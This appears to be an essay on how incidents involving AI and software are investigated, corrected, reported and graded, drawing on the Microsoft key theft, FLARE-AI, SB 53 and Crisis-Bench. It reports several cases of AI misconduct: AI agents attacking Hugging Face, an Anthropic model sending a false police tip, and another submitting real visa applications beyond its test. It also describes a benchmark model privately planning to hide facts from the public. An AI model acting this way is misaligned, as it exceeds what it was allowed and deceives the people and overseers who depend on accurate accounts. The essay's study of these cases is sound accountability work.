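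Richards and colleagues note that many people credit shared databases with much of the improvement in aviation safety. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, so the databases' contribution is uncertain. There is better evidence that investigations produce useful lessons. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Macrae of the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Macrae identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, partly because regulators had published unusually detailed reports. This gave other companies lessons they could act on, but doesn't show that they did.

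AI has incident databases modelled on aviation's, but no investigators to supply them with findings. News reports rarely contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake, and after the AI Incident Database started asking companies for responses, only 5.8% of new incidents had one. The database's incidents also come from many industries, so a lesson from a patrol robot may be of little use to someone building a chatbot.

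METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was closer to the aviation model, but it depended on OpenAI's consent. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, says that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions unanswered. It recommends making independent investigations compulsory after sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An investigator with a legal right to the records could examine how training had shaped the agents' behaviour, which METR's agreement did not cover.

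Even a legal duty to investigate doesn't guarantee that anyone will learn from the results. In Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), safety advocates complain that national agencies have published too few accident reports to generate recommendations that could make flying safer.

### Correcting a wrong explanation

The first explanation of an incident is often wrong. A company can't always prevent that, but it can correct the record. The Cyber Safety Review Board (2024), a US government panel that reviewed major cyberattacks, criticised Microsoft for taking months to do so.

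In May 2023 hackers linked to China broke into email accounts at 22 organisations, along with more than 500 personal accounts. They took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to create logins that Microsoft's systems accepted as genuine.

In a blog post on 6 September 2023, Microsoft said the hackers had most probably stolen the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. According to the Board, Microsoft had only theorised that this was technically possible. The company realised soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft told the Board in November but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024.

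During those six months, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key or whether they had taken others, despite having investigated 46 theories. Customers could reasonably have thought it had solved the case. Security teams at other organizations could also have spent time searching crash dumps when the real weakness was somewhere else. The Board listed the delay among seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

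Microsoft told the Board in November that it was still debating when to update the post, depending on how its investigation progressed. A company can withdraw a wrong explanation before it has the right one, though it is understandable to want a full answer first. Microsoft could have added a dated note in November saying that it had found no such crash dump and did not know how the theft had happened.

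The timing suggests that outside pressure helped bring about the correction. The Board asked repeatedly about a correction, and on 5 March Microsoft replied that it intended to publish one "in the near future". It did so a week later. This is only one case, and it doesn't show how many readers of the original post saw the correction.

The Board could apply this pressure because Microsoft cooperated and gave it nonpublic information. It could not compel testimony. Vasquez (2025) reports that the Trump administration abruptly fired the Board's members in January 2025. According to Lawfare, they had not finished reviewing a Chinese intrusion into US telecommunications, though the administration kept the order that had created the Board. Companies have little reason to fear questions from a board that a new president can empty in a week. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create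 cyber and AI review board* that members of both main parties proposed a new board for cyber and AI incidents in November 2026.

### Letting outsiders report flaws

Outsiders often find a model's flaws before anyone is hurt. A nurse trying out the pharmacy's chatbot might notice that it accepts impossible weights. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that developers accept standardised reports of such flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who report them in good faith. They also wanted reports to reach everyone whose models might share the flaw.

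In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system based on this work, after comparing 12 existing systems. The existing forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. Those who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in several forms, and there was little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors.

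The FLARE-AI reporting form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the answers determine which other questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. The person can then download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases.

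The nurse could therefore alert the model's developer and the AI Incident Database with one report. But the recipients are mostly developers and specialist organisations, so the nurse might still have to contact the pharmacy separately. That would be worthwhile because the pharmacy could change its system prompt the same day.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and had security researchers test early versions of the reporting system with real flaws. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The argument for the system rests mainly on software security, where similar reporting channels have existed for decades. The analogy is imperfect because a software patch can often remove a flaw completely, while retraining a model may only make a bad answer less common.

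A reporting channel also does little for accountability if the company can acknowledge the nurse's report without acting on it. Security researchers often address this by setting a deadline, after which they publish the flaw whether or not the company has fixed it. Nine of the 12 systems allow some form of public disclosure.

### Mandatory reports

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require such reports within 72 hours. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay.

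*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving government the power to check their claims. Incident reports are part of that check.

The public will see very little of these reports. SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries. In Europe, GovAI notes, developers don't have to share the lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. These laws can make a company answer to a regulator, but they do little to help engineers at other companies learn what went wrong.

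The laws also miss many incidents. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California decided the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report. The state's law, SB 53, mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Scott Wiener, who wrote it, thinks the governor should not have vetoed Wiener's earlier, broader bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that OpenAI also asked the state to strengthen the law. A stricter law would bind OpenAI's competitors too, so supporting one probably puts the company at less of a disadvantage than making the same promise alone.

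The pharmacy would not have to report the child's overdose under SB 53, because it does not develop advanced models. The same is true of most companies that offer chatbots to customers.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. The message board that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June would probably have counted. A regulator who received a report of it could have asked, two weeks before the break-in, why the test was still running. GovAI also wants better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but at first neither company knew that the agent was OpenAI's.

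Shorter deadlines help only if companies notice incidents quickly. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing in July 2026. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay, most of which came before anyone at Anthropic knew about it. California's deadline would not have helped, because it starts when the developer discovers an incident.

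Mandatory reports can also make it harder to blame the wrong cause. The federal guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls. The definition excludes incidents caused mainly by an attacker who manipulated the agent. One of Anthropic's models, for example, was supposed to practise on a copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete applications. That appears to be a control incident, and Anthropic could not have put it in the same category as a jailbreak.

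SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell whether it prevents anything. Singer and colleagues write that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### Promises with dates

When a company promises to "strengthen its safeguards", no one can clearly show that it failed unless it also said what it would do and by when. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that Microsoft publish a security plan with specific timelines and that its chief executive hold senior officers accountable for carrying it out.

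Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, writes that Microsoft responded with the Secure Future Initiative, and describes significant effort to improve the company's basic security. This praise has some credibility because Joyce sat on the Board that criticised Microsoft. But it dates from the same month as the Board's report, too early to judge whether the work succeeded.

It is better for an outside body to judge how an organisation follows up. The NTSB publishes its assessments of how organisations respond to its recommendations. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that the agency found 11 of 33 FAA responses on safety around Washington's Reagan National Airport unacceptable. One of the 11 was about whether to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. The NTSB can't force the FAA to act, but anyone can see which recommendations the FAA has resisted. No one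 keeps a comparable public record of what AI developers promised after each incident.

The pharmacy could promise that by 1 March its chatbot will ask whether a weight is in pounds or kilograms. It could also have an independent pharmacist ask the chatbot 200 dosing questions every three months and publish the number of wrong answers. If the chatbot still got 12 wrong in June, the pharmacy would have to publish that too.

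A dated promise to change is a better signal than an apology because a company that doesn't intend to change has more to lose by making one. Companies avoid dates because customers may punish a broken promise, as the response to Uber's third apologies suggests. A company may also choose targets it has nearly reached already, which is another reason to let outsiders set some of them. The argument for dated promises is good, but there is little direct evidence that companies that make them have fewer repeat incidents.

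### Scoring a statement

Outsiders could also grade the statements themselves. In *Crisis-Bench*, Lin, Ran and colleagues (2026) had 12 AI models play the head of communications at invented companies. Each model faced 80 crises, each lasting seven simulated days. Another model, GPT-5-mini, acted as the public and scored every statement from 0 to 10 on four scales, two of which concern accountability and transparency.

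| Score | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| 9–10 | Admits fault outright, with no caveats | Explains the root cause, or gives a specific scope such as the number of people affected |
| 5–8 | Acknowledges the event but turns to investigations or "complex factors" | Uses vague terms such as "technical difficulties" |
| 1–4 | Blames users, suppliers or hackers, or plays down the problem | Refuses to comment, cites confidentiality or hides behind jargon |
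| 0 | Denies the event or calls the evidence fake | Same as for 1–4 |

These descriptions are clear enough for readers to apply. For example, Microsoft's claim that Copilot users had crafted special prompts would score low for accountability, and xAI's account of its "deprecated" instructions would score well for transparency.

The judge has only public information, so it can't tell whether a statement is true. Microsoft's post about the crash dump would probably have scored 9 or 10 for transparency because it gave a specific root cause. A company could score 10 for accountability by falsely confessing, but at most 4 by truthfully blaming a hacker.

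Crisis-Bench also doesn't set out to reward candour. It tells the models to maximise the company's share price, which depends partly on public trust. If A is the accountability score, E the score for empathy and v the strength of the public evidence from 0 to 1, trust changes after each statement by

0.25 × (A + E) − 1.2 × (eᵛ − 1) × (10 − A),

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a company blames its users in a fairly sympathetic statement, with A = 2 and E = 6. If the public evidence is weak (v = 0.2), trust falls by only about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. If it is strong (v = 0.9), the same statement costs 12 points. The model therefore has a good reason to keep the evidence hidden. This may be a realistic picture of a company's incentives, but it is a bad way to grade companies.

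In one of the sample answers, GPT-5.1 played a student loan company that had overcharged about 47,000 borrowers and had known for months. After journalists published the company's internal audit, the model announced a "configuration error in a legacy system" and promised refunds and an independent review. In its private reasoning, it planned to leave out the number of borrowers and avoid any link to executives' bonuses. The refunds were a real remedy, but the technical explanation made a possible integrity failure look like a competence failure, and a judge without the private facts could not have noticed.

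Lin and colleagues conclude that "radical transparency" hurt some models, including Mistral Large 3, which revealed damaging facts too early. Yet Mistral's average transparency score (6.14) was slightly lower than that of GPT-5.1 (6.25), which ended with the highest share price. The scale evidently measures how clear a statement sounds more than how much the company reveals. GPT-5-mini, which judged the test, also competed in it and received the highest trust score.

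Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation simplifies markets and real crises. Its scales would be more useful to the public if judges applied them after an investigation, when they could compare Microsoft's post with the Board's findings, or OpenAI's first statement on Hugging Face with METR's.

### Reasons to keep some things private

Publishing a flaw before the company has fixed it can help attackers. Longpre and colleagues accept that a central collection of flaws would be a tempting target, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports. This objection justifies delaying publication, but it is much weaker once the company has fixed the flaw everywhere.

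Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as how they train their models, but other developers can often learn a great deal from an incident without learning those secrets. They mainly need to know which test was missing, which warning staff overlooked and who could override the safeguards. xAI published Grok's system prompts and continued to compete.

Privacy is a more serious concern. The parents may not want strangers to read the conversation in which they learned what to give their child. The pharmacy should ask them before publishing any of it, and an independent investigator could read in confidence the parts they don't want published. But the pharmacy can publish its system prompt without revealing anything about the family, so privacy doesn't justify withholding it.

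The hardest problem is that disclosure can discourage employees from reporting problems internally. Engineers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect them to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify. The law now mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a dangerous change may not qualify.

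GovAI suggests testing "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. Protection that is too broad will leave injured people without the evidence they need. The aviation rule is a sensible compromise. Under a similar rule, the family could still show a court the pharmacy's system prompt and the staff pharmacist's warning, but not the investigators' conclusion that the pharmacy should have acted on the warning.
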